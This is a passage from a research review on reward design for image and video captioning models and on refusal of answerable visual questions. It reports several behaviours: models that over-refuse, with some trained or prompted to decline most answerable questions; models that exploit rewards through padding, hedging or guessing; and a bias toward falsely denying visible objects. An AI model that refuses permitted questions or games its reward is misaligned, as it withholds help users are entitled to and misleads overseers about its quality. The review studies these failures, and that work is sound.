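| Fine-tuned on captions | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Then overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
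| Then overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| Then relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Then actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |

When the reward was the overall score without a reference, the model lost 13 points on counting, where a caption that gives no number gets no credit. With the relative reward, the model gained almost six points and scored higher than Gemini, which scored 48.5, so it probably did more than imitate Gemini's captions.

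This experiment doesn't prove that every overall score shortens captions. Gemini's scoring prompts both included an instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission, without specifying how much more, and that instruction may explain some of the caution. The claim-based rewards also penalise false claims more than omissions, but their weights fix the ratio.

The rewards differ less clearly on question answering. Fine-tuning on captions lowered the average by almost nine points, and every kind of reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes the recovery from overall scores as smaller, but the overall score with a reference recovered slightly more than the actor-only reward. The researchers also applied the actor-only reward to the original model without fine-tuning it on captions first, and its average rose from 66.9 to 67.5.

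### Setting the price of an omission

The severity weights let developers choose how cautious the model becomes. The researchers trained it with the relative reward and three sets of weights, then counted errors on their 160 images with human captions:

| Weights for style, omissions and false claims | Hallucinations per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 |
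| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

None of these settings has both the fewest hallucinations and the fewest missing facts. Moving from equal weights to the default reduces hallucinations by 0.58 per image but increases missing facts by 0.27. The next step reduces hallucinations by another 0.28 and increases missing facts by another 0.16.

The weights also explain why the model guesses. When the model is unsure about a detail in the reference, the default weights give a penalty of 1.25 for leaving it out and 1.6 for getting it wrong. If the number of differences stays the same, guessing has the lower expected penalty unless the guess is more than 78% likely to be wrong. With equal weights, the penalty for a wrong guess is no larger than for saying nothing, so the model should always guess. The strongest weights lower the threshold only to 75%, so this change can't be the only reason hallucinations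 drop from 1.60 to 1.32. These weights also increase the penalty for false details that the reference doesn't mention, and results may vary between training runs.

To discourage hedging, the researchers also multiply the reward by

$$\exp\big(-0.1\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{hedge}}-n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

where n_hedge is the number of phrases in the caption from a fixed list of hedges, and n_free allows one such phrase per 90 words. A 270-word caption with five hedges exceeds its allowance by two, so it keeps 82% of its reward.

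With this penalty, hedging phrases fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, or from about four to two in a 250-word caption. Hallucinations fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per image and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, so the model became more direct without a large change in either kind of error. However, the test uses the same list of phrases as the penalty, so it wouldn't detect a switch to other vague wording. The list also includes "about" and "roughly", which are often appropriate when a crowd is too large to count.

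### Captions that help another model answer questions

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, define a good caption by what a reader can do with it. Their training method gives the caption to a language model that can't see the image and asks it multiple-choice questions about the picture. If the question is about the colour of a frisbee, a caption that mentions a "red frisbee" provides the answer. The reward is the share of correct answers:

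$$R(c)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[L(c,q_k)=a_k\big]$$

Here c is the caption, q_k one of N sampled questions, a_k its correct answer and L(c, q_k) the language model's answer. The bracket equals 1 when L(c, q_k) matches a_k and 0 otherwise. A larger vision-language model wrote the questions for about 75,000 photographs, charts and documents. Xing and colleagues kept only questions that a small model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They designed this reward partly because captioning models learn to exploit judges that favour long or short answers.

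This reward has the opposite weakness to one that only counts false objects. An omission can lead to a wrong answer, but a false statement lowers the reward only if it misleads the language model on one of the questions. The model therefore usually benefits from adding a doubtful detail. Hedging doesn't lower the reward either, because "likely red" supports the right choice as well as "red" does.

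*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) tested the released CapRL model and found that its captions were about three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it started from. One photograph shows a bird on a statue's head and a stone hand reaching towards it. CapRL's caption describes a gloved hand that probably belongs to a gardener, and says the dark spots on the statue's arm may be insects.

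Tang and colleagues measured the effect on correctness in *CCCaption* (February 2026), using a judge to check individual claims from captions of images in nine datasets. CapRL's average correctness was 66.9, compared with 67.8 for the original model. The drop is under one point, and correctness rose on two of the nine datasets, though they call the result a significant increase in hallucination. The number of false claims probably increased much more than the error rate. If a caption three times as long contains three times as many claims, and about a third are wrong either way, it contains about three times as many false ones.

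### Adding a reward for correctness

CCCaption keeps the question-based reward, which Tang and colleagues call completeness, and adds one for correctness. Four models write the questions instead of one, so that the questions cover more of each image. For correctness, another model splits the caption into claims, and a judge rates up to five of them against the image. Tang and colleagues weight correctness at 0.95 and completeness at 0.05, explaining that hallucinations are sparse.

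They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both together. The table shows results on ChartQA, a chart benchmark, and OCRBench, a text-reading benchmark. "Answered" is the percentage of questions that a language model answered correctly from the caption alone.

| Reward | Charts: answered | Charts: correctness | Text: answered | Text: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
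| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding completeness alone didn't consistently increase hallucination. Correctness fell slightly on the text benchmark but rose on the chart benchmark. This reward also made captions on the text benchmark less useful for answering questions, so it didn't reliably have the intended effect. The combined reward improved all four results.

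The average gains across each set of nine datasets were smaller. The share of questions answered rose from 50.1% to 52.8%, and correctness from 70.2 to 70.6. CCCaption therefore made captions more informative without lowering their accuracy, but it hardly reduced the rate of false claims.

### Precision, recall and length

An earlier method, FeedQuill, also rewarded accuracy and completeness. Ye, Zeng and colleagues introduced it in 2025 alongside DCScore, which compares a model's caption with a detailed human one. According to Ye, Saveris and colleagues, FeedQuill splits captions into small claims and uses two trained reward models, one for precision and one for recall. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's DCScore from 23.0 to 34.5. DCScore measures much the same qualities as the reward, so this result alone doesn't show that the captions improved in other ways.

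BalCapRL uses a general-purpose judge, GPT-4o mini, instead of specially trained reward models. The first reward measures precision and counts a claim as correct only if it describes something a person could point to. The second measures recall against a reference caption from GPT-5 mini. The third is for clear, fluent and coherent language, but is zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

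Ordinary GRPO adds such rewards together before comparing the captions of an image. A precise caption with little detail can then have the same total as a detailed one with more errors, and training treats the two alike. BalCapRL standardises each reward first:

$$A=w_P\frac{P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}+w_C\frac{C-\mu_C}{\sigma_C}+w_L\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

P is precision, C recall and L language quality. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward across the captions of one image, and the w's are weights. The result is then normalised again across the training batch.

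Ye, Saveris and colleagues compared CapRL with their own method, whose parts they also removed one at a time. The table shows results on DCScore, CaptionQA (which tests how well a language model can answer questions from the caption) and CapArena (in which a judge compares pairs of captions, and a score above zero means more wins than losses). Length is relative to the original model's captions.

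| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 1.0 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 3.1 |
| BalCapRL, main version | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 1.3 |
| BalCapRL, equal weights | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 1.5 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 1.2 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 1.2 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 2.9 |
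| Without length rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 0.6 |
| Rewards added before standardising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 0.7 |

The length rule mattered more than the recall reward. Without the rule, captions shrank by almost 40% and DCScore fell below the original model's, even though the reward still included recall. Setting only an upper limit had nearly the same result, so the lower limit prevented very short captions. With the rule in place, removing recall hardly changed DCScore. A reward for completeness therefore does not always stop a model from saying less, and a minimum length can protect detail when such a reward is weak.

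A minimum length can also encourage padding, so the definition of a correct claim matters. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues stopped requiring claims to describe something people could point to, DCScore fell to 39.2 and CaptionQA to 63.5. The model had learned to add commentary. When describing three stone blocks, for example, it praised their balance and harmony at length.

Small differences on CapArena mean little, because the version with equal weights scored −12.0 in one of the paper's comparisons and −19.0 in another, with the same settings, DCScore and caption length. The improvement over the original model is larger than this gap. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BalCapRL also improved all three measures, raising DCScore from 46.0 to 53.4. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reached a DCScore of 36.6, about two points above FeedQuill.

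### An adjustable balance in CuRe

CuRe, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced for video captions, lets developers set the balance between precision and recall directly. A judge splits the caption into claims in ten categories, such as actions, objects and lighting, checks them against the video and matches the supported ones to claims in a reference caption. Suppose, for simplicity, that all claims fall into one category. If the caption has n claims, of which s are supported and m of those match the reference's n* claims, then

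$$p=\frac{m+\tfrac12(s-m)}{n}\qquad r=\frac{m+\tfrac12u}{n^*+\tfrac12u}\qquad R=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)r-\Omega$$

where u is the smaller of s − m and n* − m. A true detail that the reference lacks thus earns half credit, and u caps this credit in recall. Ω penalises captions with more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference. The weight λ is 0.7, which favours precision.

CuRe gives empty captions a precision of zero. If it gave them perfect precision because they contain no errors, an empty caption would earn a reward of 0.7. That is more than the 0.62 earned by a 20-claim caption with 16 supported claims, ten of which match a 20-claim reference.

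The rule doesn't protect against nearly empty captions. A single safe claim that matches the reference has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, for a reward of 0.715, which is more than the detailed caption earns. A harmonic mean would reverse the order, giving about 0.10 to the single claim and 0.60 to the detailed caption. The length penalty doesn't discourage nearly empty captions either, since it applies only to long ones.

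Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on Gemini's captions and then trained it with different rewards. The model didn't shorten its captions to one line. They measured the precision and recall of described events with DREAM-1K, and coverage with VCapsBench, which consists of questions about the content of each video.

| Reward | λ | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning | – | 31.4% | 38.8% | 77.5% |
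| One overall score | – | 36.5% | 38.4% | 77.3% |
| Recall only | 0 | 36.4% | 39.9% | 78.5% |
| CuRe | 0.7 | 48.2% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Precision only | 1 | 43.1% | 34.6% | 77.8% |

CuRe improved precision by almost 17 points and lost about 2.5 points of event recall, while its coverage on the other benchmark rose slightly. This is a much better trade-off than in the InstructBLIP experiment, where a precision reward removed most of the true objects. Even CuRe's precision-only version lost just four points of recall. It may have helped that training lasted only 125 steps and that the reward gave full credit only for claims in the reference, which tend to be the important ones.

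Training with the overall score also barely reduced recall or coverage in CuRe, unlike in *ClaimDiff-RL*. Overall scores therefore don't always make captions less complete, though the judge, instructions and task all differ between the two papers. All of CuRe's results come from single training runs on video and need to be confirmed on still images.

### What counts as a helpful description

These methods use three different meanings of "helpful":

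| Meaning | Test | Used in training by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Does the caption contain the facts in a reference caption? | FeedQuill, ClaimDiff-RL, BalCapRL, CuRe | The reference may lack what the user needs |
| Useful for answering questions | Can a model answer questions from the caption alone? | CapRL, CCCaption | False claims matter only if they affect an answer |
| Preferred by a judge | Does a judge rate the caption highly? | The overall scores | The judge may favour cautious or merely fluent captions |

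A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. In the tests by Ye, Saveris and colleagues, CapRL gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA but lost 16.6 on CapArena. BalCapRL without its precision reward gained about 20 points on CapArena, but its DCScore fell below the original model's. CapRL's captions may do so well on questions because a language model can find a single fact even in a long, repetitive caption.

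The definitions do not always conflict. BalCapRL and CuRe both improved question answering without using it as a reward. A language model using CuRe's captions answered an average of 53.7% of questions correctly across six video benchmarks, compared with 48.1% using the original model's captions.

A judge's preference also depends on how researchers run the comparison. Tang and colleagues also tested CapRL on CapArena, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, and it scored higher than the original model, 17.6 against −6.9. Ye, Saveris and colleagues compared the same two models and found that CapRL scored lower, −50.6 against −34.0. Differences in the judge, prompts or output limits could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, a claim that judges prefer one captioning model to another needs support from more than one judge.

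The main experiments in the four papers from 2026 include no human users. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts checked the judge's labels. Ye, Saveris and colleagues compared their combined measure of caption quality with a ranking of models based on human preferences and found a rank correlation of 0.956. This is good evidence that the measure ranks models much as people do when they compare captions side by side. But those people didn't have to use a caption to find a medicine dose or a free seat. Blind users doing such tasks might accept a longer description if it contained the answer, or might prefer a short one with fewer false details to check.

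## Refusal of answerable visual questions

A direct question, such as what dose is printed on a medicine label, forces the model to answer or decline, whereas a request for a caption does not. Training that makes a model more cautious could therefore make it decline questions that the image answers. Several studies from 2026 measure such refusals, but mostly in models that researchers prompted or trained to refuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about training against hallucination.

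### Four kinds of cautious response

*Abstention* means declining to answer. It is correct when the image lacks the evidence needed to answer the question, and false when the image contains it. The table distinguishes both from two other cautious responses, using as an example a kitchen photograph with a blue kettle on a table and a stove behind it.

| Question | Response | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
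| How much water is in the kettle? | The image doesn't show that. | Correct abstention |
| What colour is the kettle? | I can't tell from this image. | False abstention |
| What colour is the kettle? | It is possibly blue. | Hedged answer |
| Is there a stove? | No. | False denial |

A hedged answer still tells the user the colour, so it is usually less harmful than a refusal. A false denial can be more harmful than a refusal, because it misstates what is in the image and gives no sign of doubt.

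Studies differ on whether a hedged answer counts as a refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) searches each response for phrases that signal abstention, so "I can't be sure, but it looks blue" could count as a refusal. Refusal rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

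### Risk and coverage

Selective answering means that a model answers some questions and declines those it would probably get wrong. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{answer coverage}=\frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}\qquad\text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

Papers on abstention usually call the first number just "coverage", which is a different measure from the object coverage of captions. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

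Suppose three models take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Model A rarely refuses to answer, model B refuses often, and model C refuses mostly the unanswerable ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 76 | 54 | 72 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| Answerable, refused | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 80 | 10 | 10 |
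| Unanswerable, refused | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Answer coverage | 87.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Risk | 56.6% | 22.9% | 28.0% |

Model B has the lowest risk, but it refuses 40 questions that can be answered from the images and gives 18 fewer correct answers than model C. On the unanswerable questions alone, B and C would tie at 90%, and a model that refused every question would score higher than either.

The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions also favours caution. Model B gives 22 fewer correct answers than model A and 83 fewer wrong ones. If only five in every 100 questions were unanswerable, it would give about 21 fewer correct answers and about 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That could still be worthwhile for questions about medicine labels, but probably not for questions about the colour of a shirt.

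*Dr. No* (2026), which encourages abstention by adjusting a model's internal features, combines accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions into one score, using their harmonic mean. Models A, B and C would score 31.7, 67.5 and 80.0. C ranks first, but B also scores far above A, and the combined score doesn't show that B lost 22 correct answers.

### Why a test needs both kinds of question

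All 12,158 questions in *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) are unanswerable. One asks why a group of elephants has gathered by the water, which the photograph doesn't explain. On average, 28 models refused only 21.3% of the questions. The figure is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions ask for opinions or philosophical reflections, and a thoughtful reply to these may serve the user better than a refusal.

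Zhu and colleagues then trained models to refuse. To guard against over-refusal, they mixed 5,000 pairs that favoured refusal with 5,000 ordinary pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to hallucinated descriptions. SimPO, the DPO variant that averages over tokens, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.9% to 99.6%. Without answerable questions of the same kind, we can't tell whether the model recognises missing evidence or refuses almost everything.

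They tested answerable questions only with MMMU, the college-level test, where accuracy barely changed in that run. But in a second experiment, which used only COCO images for training, DPO raised refusals on new images to 99.9% and lowered MMMU accuracy from 50.9% to 17.0%. Random guessing should score higher than that, so the model may often have declined to choose an answer. SimPO caused no such fall with the same training images.

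Adding answerable questions helps only if a model can't tell them from unanswerable ones by an irrelevant cue. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked earlier tests for such cues by training a small classifier on a model's internal representation of the question alone. On one test, MM-UPD, it identified the unanswerable questions with 90.2% accuracy. On another, whose makers had blanked out table cells, a classifier that saw only the images reached 99.7%.

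He and Chen built a test, VAD-R, from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the label away. It has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 labels and confirmed 93, so a few apparent false abstentions may be justified. They asked each question both directly and with an instruction to judge only whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

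| Model | Direct question: unanswerable refused | Direct question: answerable refused | Judgement: unanswerable rejected | Judgement: answerable rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 2.6% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |

These models err almost entirely by answering too often when users simply ask a question. When asked to judge the evidence first, they reject most unanswerable questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejects most answerable ones. The prompt can thus change the false-abstention rate by more than 50 points, so a comparison of a model before and after training has to use the same prompt.

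### Prompts and multi-agent checking

In April 2026, Madhusudhan and colleagues published MM-AQA, a test with 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable items. They started from science questions in MMMU and questions about long documents. They made items unanswerable by masking part of an image, removing a page or rewriting the question to ask for unavailable information, among other changes. Two vision-language models checked the results, and people reviewed a sample.

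The study involved no training. It compared a standard prompt, which allowed the model to abstain, with a stricter one that also stated the consequences of wrong answers. In a third setup, one agent proposed an answer under the standard prompt, and a second agent either approved it or replaced it with "I don't know". The table shows the results for the science questions. The rates for refused answerable questions come from the published totals.

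| Model | Arrangement | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Answerable answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard prompt | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| | Stricter prompt | 41.7% | 5% | 59.7% |
| | Second agent | 82.9% | 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | Standard prompt | 4.9% | 1% | 68.3% |
| | Stricter prompt | 37.2% | 11% | 61.8% |
| | Second agent | 61.7% | 22% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Standard prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 50.0% |
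| | Stricter prompt | 18.2% | 2% | 47.3% |
| | Second agent | 56.2% | 29% | 36.0% |

The models hardly ever abstained with the standard prompt. The second agent caught many unanswerable questions, but it also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse half of the answerable ones. Sonnet's answer coverage fell from 99.5% to 35%, and its risk from 67% to 41%.

Sonnet refused 50% of the answerable questions, but its share of correct answers fell by only 22.5 percentage points, so it would probably have got more than half of the refused questions wrong anyway. For those questions, a refusal is better than a wrong answer. False-abstention rates should therefore be reported together with the number of correct answers.

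Allowing the two agents up to three rounds did not solve the problem. Sonnet then refused 77.8% of the unanswerable science questions, but it still refused about half of the answerable ones. With more rounds, GPT-5 refused fewer answerable questions (about 12%), but it also refused fewer unanswerable ones.

On documents, the stricter prompt worked much better. Sonnet's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 17.0% to 71.2%, while its correct answers to answerable questions fell only from 67.3% to 64.6%. Madhusudhan and colleagues stress that no system exceeded 65% on both measures. That is a harsh standard for Sonnet, whose correct answers were only 2.3 points above 65% even when it almost never refused.

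They also conclude that reliable abstention requires training rather than better prompts, but they trained no model, so their experiments can't establish this. Their results with one prompt also weaken the claim. When told to reason about the available evidence before answering, Sonnet refused 62.8% of the unanswerable science questions and correctly answered 64.3% of the answerable ones, a better balance than any multi-agent system achieved on those questions.

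Refusal rates also depended on what made the question unanswerable. With the stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet refused 78.5% of science questions rewritten to be impossible, but only 26.2% of those with a masked or cropped image. A model can detect an impossible question without relying much on the image, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that it checked the visual evidence.

### Training models to refuse

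In an October 2026 study, Suresh and colleagues compared three ways of increasing refusals. They used 900 questions from MoHoBench and three open models from 2025: InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points. An instruction about harmful requests, which didn't apply to these questions, changed the rate by between −2 and +13 points. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen.

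The researchers also trained each model on 10,000 examples with four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the desired responses, and ORPO adds a preference term to that objective. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused without any added instruction.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
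| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

DPO raised refusals by 54 points in Qwen but by less than five in InternVL3-8B, so the training method alone doesn't predict how much a model will refuse. Some of the high refusal rates also overstate how often models refused without attempting an answer. After ORPO, for example, a third of InternVL3-2B's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer.

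The third approach changed the model's internal activations without retraining it. Suresh and colleagues averaged the activations for questions that a model had naturally refused and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. Adding this difference during generation raised refusals by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model and prompt. Random changes of the same size had no comparable effect.

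To test whether the models refused answerable questions, the researchers asked every trained model to describe each of 176 images, and none refused. The models with altered activations also refused none of 704 requests to describe the same images, which used four different wordings. Changes in MMMU accuracy after training ranged from −2.2 to +0.9 points, all within sampling error.

These checks rule out blanket refusal but not refusal of specific answerable questions. The request "Explain what is in the image" is easy and looks nothing like the questions the models had learned to refuse, so a model that declined every question about a colour or a number would still pass. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't cover answerable inputs in general.

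He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decide explicitly whether to answer or abstain before writing its response, and tested it on both unanswerable questions and answerable ones of the same kind. On VAD-R, correct abstention rose from 13.3% to 86.0%, but false abstention, the share of answerable questions the model refused, rose from zero to 13.3%. Scores on three general tests, including POPE, fell by less than 0.4 points. The researchers conclude that their method avoids excessive refusal, but the VAD-R results show that false abstention can rise substantially while general scores remain stable.

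### Declining when the image is wrong

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) studies models that answer questions about images they never received. Each of its 1,000 test questions is asked with each of four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. Since the question stays the same, its wording can't reveal whether the model should answer.

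The training method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector, which connects the vision encoder to the language model, to match each question with its own image rather than others. The second trains the language model to answer when it has the right image and to decline when it has any of the other three. This second stage uses supervised training rather than preference training, on 3,000 questions with four images each, or 12,000 examples.

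The researchers applied TIDE to ten models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. The rate of unsupported answers to black or wrong images fell in every run, from 45–88% before TIDE to 3–18% after. The next table shows averages over four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
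| Unsupported answers, wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answers, wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy, right image | 47.0% | 49.1% |

The judge model tended to count more answers as unsupported than human labelers did, so these rates are probably too high. Still, the trained model clearly learned to decline much more reliably when the image was obviously unsuitable than when it was plausible but wrong.

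Accuracy on the right images rose slightly, even though the model declined to answer about one in seven of the questions, because training also improved its answers. This improvement hid the accuracy lost to refusals. On separate development questions, training only on the right images raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2% with no false abstention. When the training also included the black and wrong images, accuracy was 51.8% and false abstention 22.2%. This accuracy is higher than the untrained model's, but 4.4 points lower than with the right images alone.

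False abstention also varied greatly between runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed. One InternVL3-8B run declined to answer for 6.2% of the right images and had an accuracy of 49.6%, while another declined for 44.3% and had an accuracy of 35.9%. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers had the most false abstentions, so different levels of caution explain part of the difference between runs.

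Developers can adjust the refusal rate after training. In one Qwen run, Ahmed and colleagues made the first token of a refusal less probable. False abstention on the development questions fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while unsupported answers rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Methods without training also led to false abstention. An instruction to abstain reduced the untrained model's unsupported answers to 7.0%, but the model then declined to answer for 38.0% of the right images.

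### A bias toward "no"

A cautious model can fail an answerable question without refusing it, by saying that a visible object is absent. Yes/no questions reveal this error, but a higher score on questions about absent objects can mean either that the model recognizes objects better or that it tends to say "no".

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that the model says "yes" when its evidence for an object exceeds a threshold, and that this evidence follows normal distributions of equal spread for present and absent objects. If h is the share of present objects the model confirms and f the share of absent ones it wrongly confirms, the distance between the two distributions is

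$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(h)-\Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A stricter threshold lowers both h and f but leaves d′ unchanged. Better recognition raises d′.

The experiment by Khayatan and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two kinds of preference pair, provides the necessary figures:

| Training pairs | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | d′ |
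|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 41.5% | 1.85 |
| Same objects, different details | 88.4% | 25.2% | 1.86 |
| Different objects | 74.7% | 11.0% | 1.89 |

By this measure, preference training hardly changed the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It mainly made the model less likely to say "yes", which helped at first because the original model said "yes" too often. Average accuracy over the two kinds of question rose from 76.7% to 81.6% with the first set of pairs and to 81.9% with the second, so the second model's extra "no" answers barely improved accuracy.

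OPA-DPO seems to have improved recognition somewhat on POPE, since the hit and false-alarm rates implied by its precision and accuracy give a d′ of about 2.1 before training and 2.3 after. Accuracy still fell because the model had become too reluctant to confirm objects. These calculations assume equal spread, and both experiments used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. The bias can also go the other way, toward confirming objects too readily, and DPO's lower yes/no accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be an example.

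### Does hallucination training cause refusals?

There is little direct evidence on whether preference training against hallucination makes models refuse answerable visual questions. The yes/no results come from models trained against hallucination, but wrongly answering "no" is different from abstaining. Most of the studies that count abstentions trained models on examples where the right response was to refuse. Such models can be expected to refuse more, so these studies don't show that training on pairs of image descriptions has the same effect. Half of the pairs that Zhu and colleagues used came from a hallucination dataset, but they report no model trained on that half alone.

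The closest test is a control experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LRV-Instruction, a dataset designed to reduce hallucination that includes questions wrongly assuming an object is in the image. Afterwards, the model declined to answer for 1.4% of the right images, compared with 1.6% before. In another control, they taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images, and it declined 0.4% of the answerable ones. A model can therefore learn to reject false premises or impossible questions without the refusals spreading to ordinary questions. However, both controls used supervised training, and preference training could have a different effect.

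A reward that penalises only false objects could in principle encourage refusals. But on-policy training can reinforce only responses that the model writes, and the untrained models that Suresh and colleagues tested never refused to describe an image. A model can get the same reward much more easily by writing shorter captions. DPO doesn't have this limit, since it can move probability to responses outside its training pairs, but its loss doesn't specifically favour refusals.

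A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could give VAD-R's questions to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to a version trained against hallucination, using the same prompt, and count refusals, hedged answers and false denials separately. The original refuses none of the 150 answerable questions when asked directly, so even six refusals after training would be a statistically significant increase.

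## Scores on general multimodal benchmarks

Preference training against hallucination can also change how well a model answers ordinary questions about images. Researchers measure this with general benchmarks and call a fall in scores a capability regression or an "alignment tax". Published results range from small gains to a loss of almost 17 points. Some of the largest losses may come from answer formats or test set-ups rather than a loss of visual ability.

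### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GQA | Reasoning about objects and their relations, with short open-ended answers |
| SEED-Bench | A broad range of visual skills, in about 14,000 multiple-choice questions |
| MME | Perception, such as counting and reading text, and cognition, such as calculation, with yes/no questions |
| VQAv2 | Short questions about everyday photographs, chosen so that the wording alone doesn't give away the answer |
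| TextVQA | Questions that require reading text in a photograph |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions that combine several skills, graded by a language model |
| HallusionBench | Yes/no questions with misleading, conflicting or incomplete clues |

MME's ten perception tasks are worth up to 2,000 points and its four cognition tasks up to 800, so a fall of 100 points is less than 4% of the maximum total. Some studies add ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, or LLaVA-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies to 60 conversational tasks.

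A lower score on these tests is a different problem from a shorter caption. A user can still ask about a kitchen window that the caption left out, but asking again won't help if the model can no longer read a label.

Caption detail and benchmark scores can also fall separately, so stable scores are not evidence that captions kept their detail. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, DA-DPO reduced LLaVA-OneVision's object coverage by 10.7 points but its SEED-Bench score by only 0.2. Ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage by 7.4 points but lowered its GQA score by 16.7.

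### Losses after DPO

In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported these general scores for the three older models in their coverage tests:

| Model | Training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1,511 | 63.8 |
| | DPO | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1,409 | 70.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1,407 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1,497 | 71.2 |
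| | DPO | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1,451 | 74.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1,474 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1,580 | 80.0 |
| | DPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1,545 | 72.9 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1,551 | 73.7 |

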